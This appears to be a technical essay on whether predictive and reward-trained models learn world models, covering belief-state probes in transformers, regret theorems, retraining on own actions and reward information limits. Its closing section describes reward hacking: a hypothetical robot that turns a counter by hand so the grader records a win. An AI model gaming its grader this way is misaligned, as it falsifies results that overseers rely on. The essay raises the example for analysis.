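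An older theorem makes this exact for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. If such a network predicts every next token as well as possible, its memory must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can use the whole preceding context at every step, so Shai and colleagues treat belief states in transformers as a hypothesis and test it.

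### Looking for belief states in networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' activations. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. They found the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations. It emerged gradually over training, and the regression also worked on held-out inputs. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed.

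In Mess3, however, one can calculate the belief state from the next-token probabilities, so the network might have represented only those. To tell the two apart, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Distances between points in the network's representation closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but the match with distances between next-token probabilities was much weaker (R² = 0.31). The belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. By the final layer, the network had dropped distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

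A network can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without doing so. The loss bound therefore constrains the probabilities a network gives, but researchers have to find out by experiment how the network stores information.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how small transformers compute the belief states of Mess3. Exact updating goes step by step, because each belief depends on the one before. Attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, processes them in parallel. In these networks, it added up a separate correction for each earlier token, giving distant tokens less weight. The sum approximated the belief states but formed a recognisably different fractal,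 which the next stage of the network brought close to the exact one.

Real language has far more hidden variables than these toy processes. Ten variables with eight values each have over a billion joint states. No network could store a separate probability for each state, but it could keep one small belief state per variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports this arrangement in networks trained on several hidden processes at once, though again with synthetic data.

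A test on more natural text gave weaker results. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a base model write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5 per cent chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the documents. Regression on the new model's activations identified the current direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the writer's probabilities. For the full belief state, R² was 0.49.

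Much of this may not reflect knowledge of how the hidden variable changes. Jerpelea also trained a control model on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so training on the ring seems to have added only about 0.08. Each token carried roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the direction, so a model could track it rather badly without much excess loss.

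Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six existing language models 20,000-token sequences from hidden processes, which the models had to work out from the prompt. Across 40 processes, regression on the best layer's activations recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different belief state, the models' predictions shifted toward those that state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

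The high R² values probably overstate how well the models tracked the processes. Activations from sequences with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high values for three of the four families of processes. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, were typically about as accurate as those of an observer who knows the process but sees only the last three to five tokens. The researchers also selected processes of a kind that language models predict well. They tested only one version of each model, so their results do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training.

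None of these processes responds to actions. To predict them well, a network needs information about what the hidden state probably is now and how it tends to change, but not about what would happen if someone intervened. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate exactly the same stream of tokens, so even perfect prediction does not identify the mechanism behind the stream.

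### Are base models myopic?

Training scores a base model on one token at a time, and Theorem 2 proves that perfect behaviour on immediate goals reveals nothing about transition probabilities. Together, these facts may seem to imply that a base model is "myopic" in the theorem's sense and needs no world model until someone trains it on long tasks. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) even describes such a model as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next symbol as the action.

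Richens and colleagues define a myopic agent by the goals it can achieve, not by the form of its training loss. Its regret has a useful bound for immediate goals but not for deeper ones. A network trained to predict one token at a time may or may not achieve deep goals stated in a prompt, and we can only find out by testing it.

The proof of Theorem 2 also depends on the fact that a choice between actions, such as the robot's choice between two reset buttons, only ranks them. A base model assigns each outcome a probability, and its expected loss is lowest when those probabilities are correct. Because a transition function consists of one-step probabilities, a model's single-step predictions can reveal information about it that a single choice of action can't.

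One-step probabilities also determine the probabilities of long sequences. In the coin example, the chance of three heads is 0.7 × 0.757 × 0.806, or 0.427, which is also the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³. Similarly, a model that predicts the machine's log gives a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of restarts and failures in ten presses. We could add up the probabilities of all the sequences with at most seven restarts to find which lamp the robot should light.

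The model itself might still choose the wrong lamp. If a prompt states the diagnostic goal, a base model predicts which lamp a text of that kind would name next, and the author of such a text might not have calculated the best choice. A base model can therefore have accurate probabilities and still have high regret.

The worry about long stretches is partly justified, however, because excess losses add up. Over a text of H tokens they total H × L on average, so the error in the probability of an event that depends on the whole text can be as large as √(HL/2). For L = 0.001, this bound is 0.22 at 100 tokens and reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens, beyond which it no longer limits the error. Chen and colleagues prove that, even for a very simple class of models, the total excess loss can grow in proportion to length whatever the fitting method.

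They also found that, in a graph-reasoning task, later checkpoints with lower loss were sometimes worse at producing a correct answer within a fixed number of attempts. Success depended more on what they call coverage. A model has good coverage if it rarely gives a text from the data a probability many times too low. In their experiments, total excess loss rose with text length but coverage did not get worse, so a model's distribution over long texts may be more useful than √(HL/2) suggests.

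*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that training contexts come from the corpus, whereas a model generating text continues from its own earlier tokens. If it produces a context that people rarely write, f is very small and the loss bound barely constrains the model's predictions there.

### Rare contexts and actions that nobody took

To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in a context that accounts for one prediction in 10,000, a model's excess loss would have to be at most 0.000002 nats. A model can therefore be extremely accurate on average and badly wrong in rare contexts. For example, a network that predicts routes through a city almost perfectly may still have an incoherent map of its streets. The rare contexts may include the ones that matter most. People avoid commands that would wipe a disk, so logs contain few examples of what happens next, and the bound is weakest for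 dangerous actions like these.

If nobody ever took an action in a certain situation, f is zero and the model can predict any outcome for that action there without increasing its loss. Suppose overheating causes half of all stalls and jamming causes the other half. Pressing reset works on 95 per cent of overheated machines and 45 per cent of jammed ones, or 70 per cent overall. Technicians look at the machine first, then press reset if it has overheated or call an engineer if it has jammed.

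If the technicians' log records the kind of stall, the entry "jammed, pressed reset" never occurs, and even a perfect predictor of the log may be wrong about what would happen if someone pressed reset on a jammed machine. If the log doesn't record the kind of stall, all stalls look the same in it, and 95 per cent of the recorded presses work. A model with no excess loss then predicts a restart after a press with probability 0.95. A robot that relied on this figure and pressed reset at every stall would succeed only 70 per cent of the time. Collecting more logs from the same technicians would not help.

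Theorem 1 does not have this gap, because it assumes low regret on goals that involve any action in any state, including pressing reset on a jammed machine. An agent that meets this assumption must have learned about jammed machines somehow. A predictor could learn the same thing from a log in which someone sometimes pressed reset regardless of the kind of stall. The agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had similar data. They planned with a model fitted to a record of random actions, in which no action was systematically missing from any state.

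## What changes in theory when a predictor is retrained on its own actions

Anyone can turn a predictor into an agent without reward training. A program gives the model the history so far, has it predict what a capable person would do next, carries out that action and adds the result to the history. A model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess this way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two reasons why such an agent can do badly even if the predictor is perfect. Both come from the structure of the data, so a larger network or more data of the same kind would not help, but retraining the model on its own actions, with real feedback on their results, does.

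In one of these failures, the model mispredicts the effects of its own actions, and retraining corrects those predictions. In the other, the predictions are already correct before retraining, which changes only the actions the model chooses.

### When a model's own actions count as evidence

Suppose an expert stock trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. A log records her trades and profits but not what she knew. If rises and falls are equally common, a perfect predictor of the log assigns a probability of one half to buying and one half to selling. After either trade, it assigns a probability of 1 to a profit.

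If the model does the trading, it buys or sells at random because it can't see which way the share will go. It profits half the time but predicts a profit with certainty after every trade. In the log, a purchase was evidence that the share was about to rise, and the model assigns the same probabilities after its own purchases, even though it picked them at random. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion. The technicians who pressed reset only on overheated machines left a log with the same flaw.

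*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already explained the problem in terms of cause and effect. It distinguishes the probability of a profit given that someone bought, P(profit | buy), from the probability of a profit when the purchase is imposed from outside, P(profit | do(buy)). In the trader example, the first is 1 and the second is 1/2. An agent needs the second to plan, but training on the trader's log gives it the first.

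The error can also reinforce itself. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model of the expert's play starts with a probability of 0.2 that each machine is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to 1/13. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best one, so a model that treats its own play as the expert's raises the probability to 1/3 and becomes more likely to play machine 3 again, despite the loss.

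Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays in which a model made this mistake, and it settled on a wrong machine in two of them. When the model learned only from the payouts, and not from its own choice of machine, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models might do something similar. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper, then treats its own guess as evidence that he did, because people who name an author usually know who it is. This could plausibly explain why some models repeat claims they have made up, but neither group tested it on a large language model. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect should be negligible when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

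Their own remedy requires an expert who sees the hidden facts and says, at each step of the model's attempt, what she would have done. Douglas and colleagues need only real results. When the model trades without knowing the share's direction, half its purchases come before a rise, so a predictor of this new log gives a profit the correct probability of 1/2. In general, the new log teaches the model

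the sum over o of P(s | a, o) × P(o),

where o is the hidden fact, a the action and s the result. The old log weighted each hidden fact by how often an expert who saw it would take that action. For the new weights to be right, the hidden fact must be independent of the model's choice.

Retraining therefore gives the model information about the effects of actions that the expert's log could not have provided. This works only if the results come from the world. If the model generated the profits as well as the trades, training on its output would only confirm the delusion. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about models that learn from web text written by earlier models.

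### When a good first move looks like a bad one

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the other failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, with a card game. A player chooses three cards in turn, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever the other two cards are. A player who opens with a diamond and later chooses a heart loses.

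The training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who open with a diamond win, compared with half of those who open with a heart, so a third of the winners opened with a diamond. If a program queries a perfect predictor for the opening card of a winning game, the predictor gives the diamond a probability of only 1/3, although the diamond is the right card.

If the agent opens with a diamond, it always chooses diamonds for the other two cards, because every winning game with that opening continues that way. It would therefore win every time it opened with a diamond. But the probability of 1/3 reflects how the random players continued after a diamond, and most of them lost.

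Retraining gradually removes this error. The new agent plays as the old agent did in the games it won. Douglas and colleagues calculate the fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and applying their definition again gives the later rows of this table.

| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Predictor asked for winning play | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
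| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

In a third of all games, the predictor's agent wins with diamonds, and in another third it wins with hearts. These wins are evenly split between the two suits, so the next agent opens with a diamond half the time. After that, each retraining doubles the odds that the agent opens with a diamond.

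The predictor represented the rules correctly throughout. The random players had tried all eight sequences, so the predictor had the correct chance of winning for each sequence. A search program could have used those chances to find the three diamonds immediately. Retraining cut the agent's regret from 1/3 to 1/10 without adding any information about the dynamics.

Careless retraining could even make a predictor lose knowledge. Under the definition Douglas and colleagues use, retraining changes only the choice of cards. If a developer instead trained the whole predictor only on winning games, every heart in its training data would have won, and it would learn that hearts always win.

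The problem gets worse in longer games. If the player needed ten diamonds in a row, the predictor, when asked for winning play, would open with a diamond in only one of every 257 games, and raising this to half would take eight retrainings. An agent built from a predictor of mediocre players can therefore look competent at short tasks but avoid the best plan whenever it needs many good moves in a row.

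### Does retraining always lead to the best play?

Douglas and colleagues prove that it does, under some strong assumptions. They write the retrained policy as

G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, R = 1),

which is the probability that the old policy π took action a in state s, given that it went on to win (R = 1). The task must have a fixed maximum length and finitely many states and actions, the agent must see the state, and it must learn at the end whether it has won. If the starting policy gives every action in every state some probability, applying G repeatedly leads to an optimal policy.

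In a task with only one decision, the policy after k applications is proportional to

π₀(a) × P(R = 1 | a)^k,

where π₀ is the starting policy. An action that always wins gains on one that wins half the time by a factor of two per round, as with the diamond and the heart. Two actions that win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 separate much more slowly. If they start out level, it takes six rounds before the better one is twice as likely as the other.

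The theorem also assumes that each retraining reproduces the winners' behaviour exactly, which a real network trained on a limited number of games won't do. Douglas and colleagues therefore tested retraining on small Decision Transformers, transformers trained on records of play marked with the reward. To get good play from one, the program gives it a record marked as a success to continue.

In one test, the model had to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one at a time. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model was not given it. After flipping the last switches, the model still predicted with near certainty that the lock would open. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between its predictions of success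 and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the rate at which it found the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play found the code in about 0.05 per cent of games. Retraining therefore made the model's predictions of its own success much more accurate but barely raised its success rate, the reverse of the result in the card game.

In the other test, a model learned noughts and crosses from all 255,168 possible games and then played against a random opponent. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. This fits the theory, since the model had already seen every legal game, though it may have learned something new about its opponent. The original training data included each possible game once, so a move that ended the game appeared only once, while a move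 that let play continue appeared in many games. The data therefore understated how often a random opponent would win immediately, and the retraining games could have corrected that bias.

### Reward training as reweighting

Developers who use reinforcement learning on language models usually do something gentler than keeping only the winners. The common objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective is

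π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives to text x, r(x) is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for any policy π equals β log Z − βD(π ‖ π*). The divergence D is never negative, so the objective is highest when D is zero and π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model chooses between an action with probability 0.1 and reward 1, and another with probability 0.9 and reward 0. At β = 0.5, the first has a weight of 0.1 × e², or 0.74, and the second keeps its weight of 0.9. The probability of the first action rises to 0.74/1.64, or 0.45. At β = 0.25, it rises to 0.86. If the first action's probability had started at zero, it would stay at zero for any reward and any positive β.

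At the optimum, the ratio between two texts' probabilities changes only if their rewards differ. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues connect this with the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen when they trained only for reward.

They conclude that this kind of training should be understood as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for it. They acknowledge that this view does not explain some things, such as why reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

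Repeated retraining on wins and the method that gives π* both reweight the actions the model already takes. At least for a single decision, the first is a special case of the second. If the reward is the logarithm of an action's chance of winning and β is 1/k, the formula for π* becomes the one for k applications of G.

The formula describes the end point of training, and a network might take an unusual path towards it or never reach it. It also assumes that the model writes the whole text. If the text included the environment's replies, the formula would raise the probability of lucky replies along with that of good actions, but an agent can't choose the replies it gets. For a single action with an uncertain result, r has to be the average reward.

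### The base model barrier

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they often assign very small ones, which may be just as bad in practice. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many reward queries training needs to reduce the average chance of a wrong answer to ε. In their setting, each problem has exactly one right answer, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. Training adjusts only one layer of the model, on top of fixed features. They assume that some setting of this layer scores every right token above its rivals by at least γ.

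| Situation | Reward queries, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Base model gives the right answer with probability at least α | (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² |
| Worst case, reward only for a complete right answer | (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² |
| Worst case, reward after each right token | (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² |

With k = 10 possible tokens and answers N = 20 tokens long, k^N is 10²⁰ and Nk is 200. If the base model finds the right answer once in a hundred attempts, 1/α is 100. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment, 1/α was about 29 for the model that learned to produce the quotation and 200 for the one that never did.

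Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this exponential complexity the base model barrier. It arises when the base model is no more likely than random guessing to produce the right answer. They prove that no other algorithm with the same base model and rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining doesn't always help. Unless pretraining uses nearly enough labelled examples to reach the target error without reward training, there are problems on which every pretraining method leaves too many right answers at chance level.

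Their simulation showed the same pattern. In four of the 32 groups of problems, the base model gave the right answer a probability below 10⁻¹². Rewarding only complete answers left the average for these four groups at zero throughout training, but rewarding each right token raised it.

A worst case may be far from typical. Real tasks often have many acceptable answers, in which case α would be their total probability. Training on problems the model can sometimes solve may also help with similar ones it can't solve yet, and this can happen even in a simple model with one adjustable layer. The theorem shows only that such help isn't guaranteed.

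The barrier also concerns finding a rewarded answer, which is different from knowing how the world works. A model might correctly predict the effect of every command and still have almost no chance of writing the right twenty commands in order. A reward for partial progress, or a search program that uses the model's predictions, could overcome this difficulty.

### How much can a reward teach?

*STRIDE* (2026) states that a reward carries no more information about what the model needs to learn than the reward's own entropy. The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward is at most one bit, and it reaches one bit only if the model passes half the time. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attempt yields at most 0.08 bits on average.

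Training on text provides far more information than reward training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides a rough figure for GPT-4's size by a rough figure for its training data and gets about 3 bits of model capacity per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which asks why reward training works at all with so little information, says an attempt at a task can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

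A few bits of reward can be enough to change a model's behaviour substantially when it already has the relevant knowledge. The predictor in the card game needed only one bit, specifying which card to play first. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing the best of several training runs. Picking one run out of eight conveys at most three bits, but that doesn't limit the improvement, since even one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. So the low information content of rewards is a poor argument that reward training can have only small effects on behaviour.

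The argument is stronger when applied to how much new knowledge of the world rewards can supply. If nobody in the training text ever pressed reset on a jammed machine, a robot has to find out for itself how often that works. If it works 45 per cent of the time, a hundred attempts with a pass-or-fail reward would give an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points. At a hundred attempts each, 10,000 combinations of state and action would take a million attempts, unless what the robot learned about one combination carried over to others.

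Even then, the policy might not contain the information. If the robot's only goal is to get the machine running, and calling an engineer works more often than pressing reset, reward training only needs to teach it to call the engineer. The robot could learn to call the engineer just as well if pressing reset worked 10 per cent of the time.

The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. The robot's attempts also produce error messages, sensor readings and web pages, which can contain thousands of bits about how the environment responds. If developers include these responses in the prediction loss, the model learns from them directly. If they mask the responses and train only on the reward, the stock-trading model could learn to avoid trades that fail too often and still predict a profit after every trade it makes.

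### Which premises of the regret theorems does this help with?

Retraining mainly helps a predictor meet the low-regret requirement. How much it helps depends on the goals, and for the diagnostic goals the benefit can be surprisingly small. In the bet on ten presses of the reset button, the robot must make the same ten presses with either lamp, so careless play after the bet hurts both sides equally. This avoids the problem in the card game, where the better opening demanded more skill.

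Suppose a log recorded many robots that each lit a lamp at random and then played on, with the wins marked. A perfect predictor asked for winning play would light each lamp with probability equal to that side's chance of winning. For a bet on at most seven restarts versus more than seven, it would light the green lamp 62 per cent of the time, and its regret would be about 0.15. Across all possible bets of this kind, its highest regret would be 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. Cifuentes's theorem for random policies requires regret below 1/2, so it would apply to this predictor without any reward training. Retraining the predictor once would lower its highest regret to about 0.11.

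Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the robots in the log lit the green lamp whatever the bet was. On a bet where green means at most five restarts, green wins only 15 per cent of the time, but the predictor, when asked for winning play, would still light it in 61 per cent of cases. Its regret would be about 0.51, just too high for the theorem to apply. One retraining would lower it to 0.18. Retraining would not change what the predictor knew about the reset button, but the theorem's guarantee would now cover what its choices revealed on this bet.

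The technicians' log causes a different problem, because a predictor trained on it predicts that 95 per cent of presses will work instead of 70 per cent. If it bet on the side it rates more likely, it would choose "more than eight restarts" over "at most eight" and have a regret of 0.82. Reweighting old knowledge cannot fix this, because the knowledge is wrong. The robot has to press the button itself and learn from its rewards or by predicting the results.

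The convergence theorem covers one goal at a time, whereas the regret theorems assume low regret across a whole family of goals. A robot trained to restart machines might generalise to bets about how often they restart, but neither the reweighting formula nor the convergence proof implies that it will. The convergence proof also requires the starting policy to try every action in every state at least occasionally. A base model that has learned from careful people may give disastrous actions almost no probability, so it will seldom try them and find out what they do.

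## Which assumptions of the theorems reinforcement learning brings closer

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that acts on stated goals and has low regret on a wide range of them, including deep ones. It also assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a path from any state to any other. Training can change the agent, but the environment depends on where someone runs the agent. The table compares a base model with three kinds of model that developers have trained further.

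| Premise | Base model | Chat model | Reasoning model trained on single answers | Agent trained on multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a stated goal | Only where text of that kind would | Yes, by writing an answer | Yes, by writing an answer | Yes, by taking actions |
| Goal depth in training | No goals | One answer | One answer, after long reasoning | Many steps |
| Low regret | Not a training target | For answers that people prefer | For answers that a program can check | For tasks like those in training |
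| Breadth of goals | No goals | Wide, but every goal is an answer | Narrower, often mathematics and code | Whatever tasks the developers have built |
| Finite, stationary environment with a way back | No environment in training | Only the text | Only the text | Depends on the sandbox, website or tool |

### From one answer to many steps

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, formally defines the difference between the last two columns. When developers reward single answers, the state is one prompt, the whole answer is one action, and the episode always ends after it. When they train an agent on multi-step tasks, the model sees only part of the state, and each action leads to a new state according to a transition function.

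If every token counted as an action, a long answer would take thousands of steps. But the environment would still only append tokens, so the model could never return to an earlier state.

The formal description of a language agent is much closer to the theorems. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent is a policy that takes an observation and a goal, writes out some reasoning and then acts. It receives a single reward at the end if it succeeds. This is a goal-conditioned policy whose goals are written in ordinary language instead of logical formulas.

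*AgentGym-RL* (2025) uses a similar description but assumes deterministic transitions, which makes depth far less important. If pressing reset always works or never does, one of the two bets on a single press is certain to win and the other to lose. A deterministic robot with any regret below 1 must choose the winning bet, so a goal of depth 3 reveals the transition exactly.

Multi-step training is not strictly necessary. In a diagnostic goal, only the first action conveys information, and Nayebi lets the agent report its bet separately from the actions that follow. A reasoning model could answer "green" or "red" in a single reply while a program pressed the button. If developers rewarded it for many such answers, it could learn to bet on long sequences with low regret without ever having acted.

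### Premises that belong to the environment

Zhu assumes that the environment stays fixed during an episode but may differ between episodes, and that the agent has to work out which one it is in. Suppose a robot serves two plants whose reset buttons differ in reliability. If the state includes the plant, nothing the robot does at one plant takes it to the other, so some states of the combined environment can't be reached from others. Theorem 1 could still apply to each plant separately. But a robot that can't tell the plants apart at the start has to bet on the button before it knows which plant it is in.

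Irreversible actions cause more trouble. An agent can't unsend an email, but a diagnostic goal with ten tries requires it to return to the same state ten times. If an action allows only one try, the onlooker can use only the shortest bet, which shows at most whether the action works more or less than half the time. Developers could make many more states reachable by giving the agent a command that restores a saved copy of its sandbox, though Zhu points out that real environments may not offer easy resets. A reset between episodes doesn't help, because the agent has to complete each goal within one episode.

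Training can also move an agent away from the theorems' conditions. The objective Zhang and colleagues give for agents discounts later rewards, so success is worth less the longer it takes. Cifuentes's result for hidden states might not hold under this kind of time penalty.

### Why breadth is the hardest premise

Developers reward agents for tasks that somebody wants done, such as finding a fact or repairing a program. The proof requires agents to succeed at either-or goals about arbitrary transitions, and one option in each goal is met when the machine mostly stays stalled, which nobody would want a robot to achieve.

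As Richens and colleagues reply, the proof needs only about n such goals for each transition. That is few compared with all goals of depth n, whose number Cifuentes describes as doubly exponential in n, but the total is still large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 51 thresholds for each (fifty tries, or depth 101), there are 102,000 goals. With 10,000 states and 100 actions, there would be ten billion combinations before counting thresholds.

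Nayebi's theorem relaxes the requirement further, to low regret on average over this set. But the average weights every possible next state equally, and most of them almost never follow a given action. In a deterministic environment with 20 states, an agent that always bets against the change in question is wrong about only one next state in 20, so its average regret is just under 0.05. Its bets imply that every transition probability is zero, and the average error of those estimates is also 0.05. With 10,000 states, both figures would be about 0.0001, even though the agent knows nothing about what its actions do.

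This is consistent with the theorem, because the average error is small, but it means that low average regret in a large environment is weak evidence of a useful world model. Nayebi's argument applies to each transition separately, so it should also work for an average that gives more weight to outcomes that occur, though an evaluator would then have to know which outcomes those are.

Some ordinary tasks contain a suitable set of bets. One is the maintenance robot's choice between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer, where ordinary jobs of different lengths serve the same purpose as diagnostic goals. If a perfect robot repairs the machine when the job has four steps and fetches the engineer when it has five, an onlooker who knows that the engineer has a 0.6 chance of success can place each step's chance of working between 0.88 and 0.90.

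The inference depends on a close choice between the repair and an alternative whose chance of success the onlooker knows. If the engineer always came, the onlooker could learn almost nothing about the repair steps from the robot's choices. A coding agent that always reinstalls a broken package may not need to know how often a patch would have worked. Training on useful tasks therefore seems likely to produce a partial world model at best, covering the transitions that close decisions depend on. More kinds of task would add more such decisions, but developers choose tasks for their usefulness and may leave large gaps.

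### How much one reward can reveal

The extreme case is an agent that pursues a single reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much one can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward in it. They chose this setting partly because they think the class of goals in Theorem 1 "feels unnatural".

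Their observer begins by treating all transition functions as equally likely. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it is a table with one action for each state. With n states and m actions there are mⁿ such tables. If one table is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of the actions gives an environment in which another table is optimal. Each table is therefore optimal in an equal share of all environments, and ties are so rare that they have probability zero. Learning which table is optimal leaves one environment in mⁿ, which amounts to exactly

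n log₂ m bits.

The result holds for any reward that is a non-constant function of the state, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed number of steps, or a long-run average.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, the most a table of this size can hold. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so even one bit about each would require 1,900 bits. Getting that many would take optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards, and more if the policies revealed overlapping information.

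Harwood and colleagues leave open the cases of policies that are only close to optimal, choose at random, or use memory. Their result extends to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, but a person who knows what "save" and "delete" usually do does not have such a prior and would generally learn less from the policy.

The bits also don't necessarily determine any single probability. Suppose a machine is either stalled or running, and each minute a robot either presses reset or applies oil. The robot earns a reward for every minute the machine runs.

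| State and action | Chance of running a minute later, plant A | Chance of running a minute later, plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled, press reset | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Stalled, apply oil | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Running, press reset | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Running, apply oil | 0.95 | 0.30 |

In both plants, the best policy is to press reset when the machine has stalled and apply oil when it is running. The machine then runs about 93 per cent of the time at plant A and about 3 per cent at plant B. Someone who saw only the robot's policy could not tell which plant it came from.

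With two states and two actions, the policy carries two bits, one for which action is better in each state. Before seeing the policy, an observer who considered all probabilities equally likely would expect reset to restart a stalled machine half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After seeing it, the observer's estimate rises to 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.24. So a policy can carry information about an environment even though Theorem 2, on immediate goals, rules out any bound on the environment's transition probabilities, but most of that information is about which action is better.

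### Models that preserve only what matters to the task

An agent that plans needs more than a ranking of actions, but it may not need the true dynamics. Many planning methods calculate a state's value by averaging, over the possible next states, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for chosen sets of policies and value functions.

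Suppose pressing reset leaves the machine running with probability 0.7, overheated with probability 0.2 and jammed with probability 0.1. If a running machine is worth 10 and an overheated or jammed one is worth 4, the expected value is 8.2. A model that never predicts overheating and gives jamming a probability of 0.3 produces the same value. If a jammed machine is worth only 1, the true expected value is 7.9, and a model that never predicts overheating can still match it by raising the probability of running to about 0.77. This second model is wrong about all three outcomes, but the robot would plan just as well with it as long as it used only these values.

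Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, policies that cover every action and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of the 1,900 dimensions free, and twenty such functions leave none. Here too, a wide range of goals forces a model towards the actual dynamics, since different goals give states different values.

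A narrow model can be an advantage. In two small navigation and catching games and a pole-balancing task, Grimm and colleagues compared models fitted to values with models fitted to predict every transition as well as possible. The models fitted to values mostly led to better policies, especially when the models were too small to represent the environment fully. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), adds that ordinary model learning may devote effort to irrelevant features of the environment. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, succeeds partly because it learns a model that fits many policies and value functions at once.

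MuZero has a separate component that serves as its model, which a language agent usually lacks, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests how reward training and text prediction could shape a network differently. Prediction loss penalises errors even when they affect no task, while reward penalises only those that lead to worse actions. A robot that confuses overheating with jamming could have no regret at its job and still lose badly when asked to bet on which of the two will come next.

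### Low regret for the grader

So far we have assumed that the reward measures success at the stated goal. In practice, an agent may find a way to satisfy its grader without achieving the goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose a counter records how often a machine restarts, the grader reads only the counter, and the robot can turn the counter by hand. The robot bets on the number of restarts in ten presses. It lights the green lamp every time, presses the button, and then sets the counter to whatever number makes green win. Its regret is zero according to the grader, but 0.82 according to the actual restarts on the bet at k = 5, because the button works 70 per cent of the time. An onlooker who trusted the grader's record and applied the method of Theorem 1 would estimate that the button never works.

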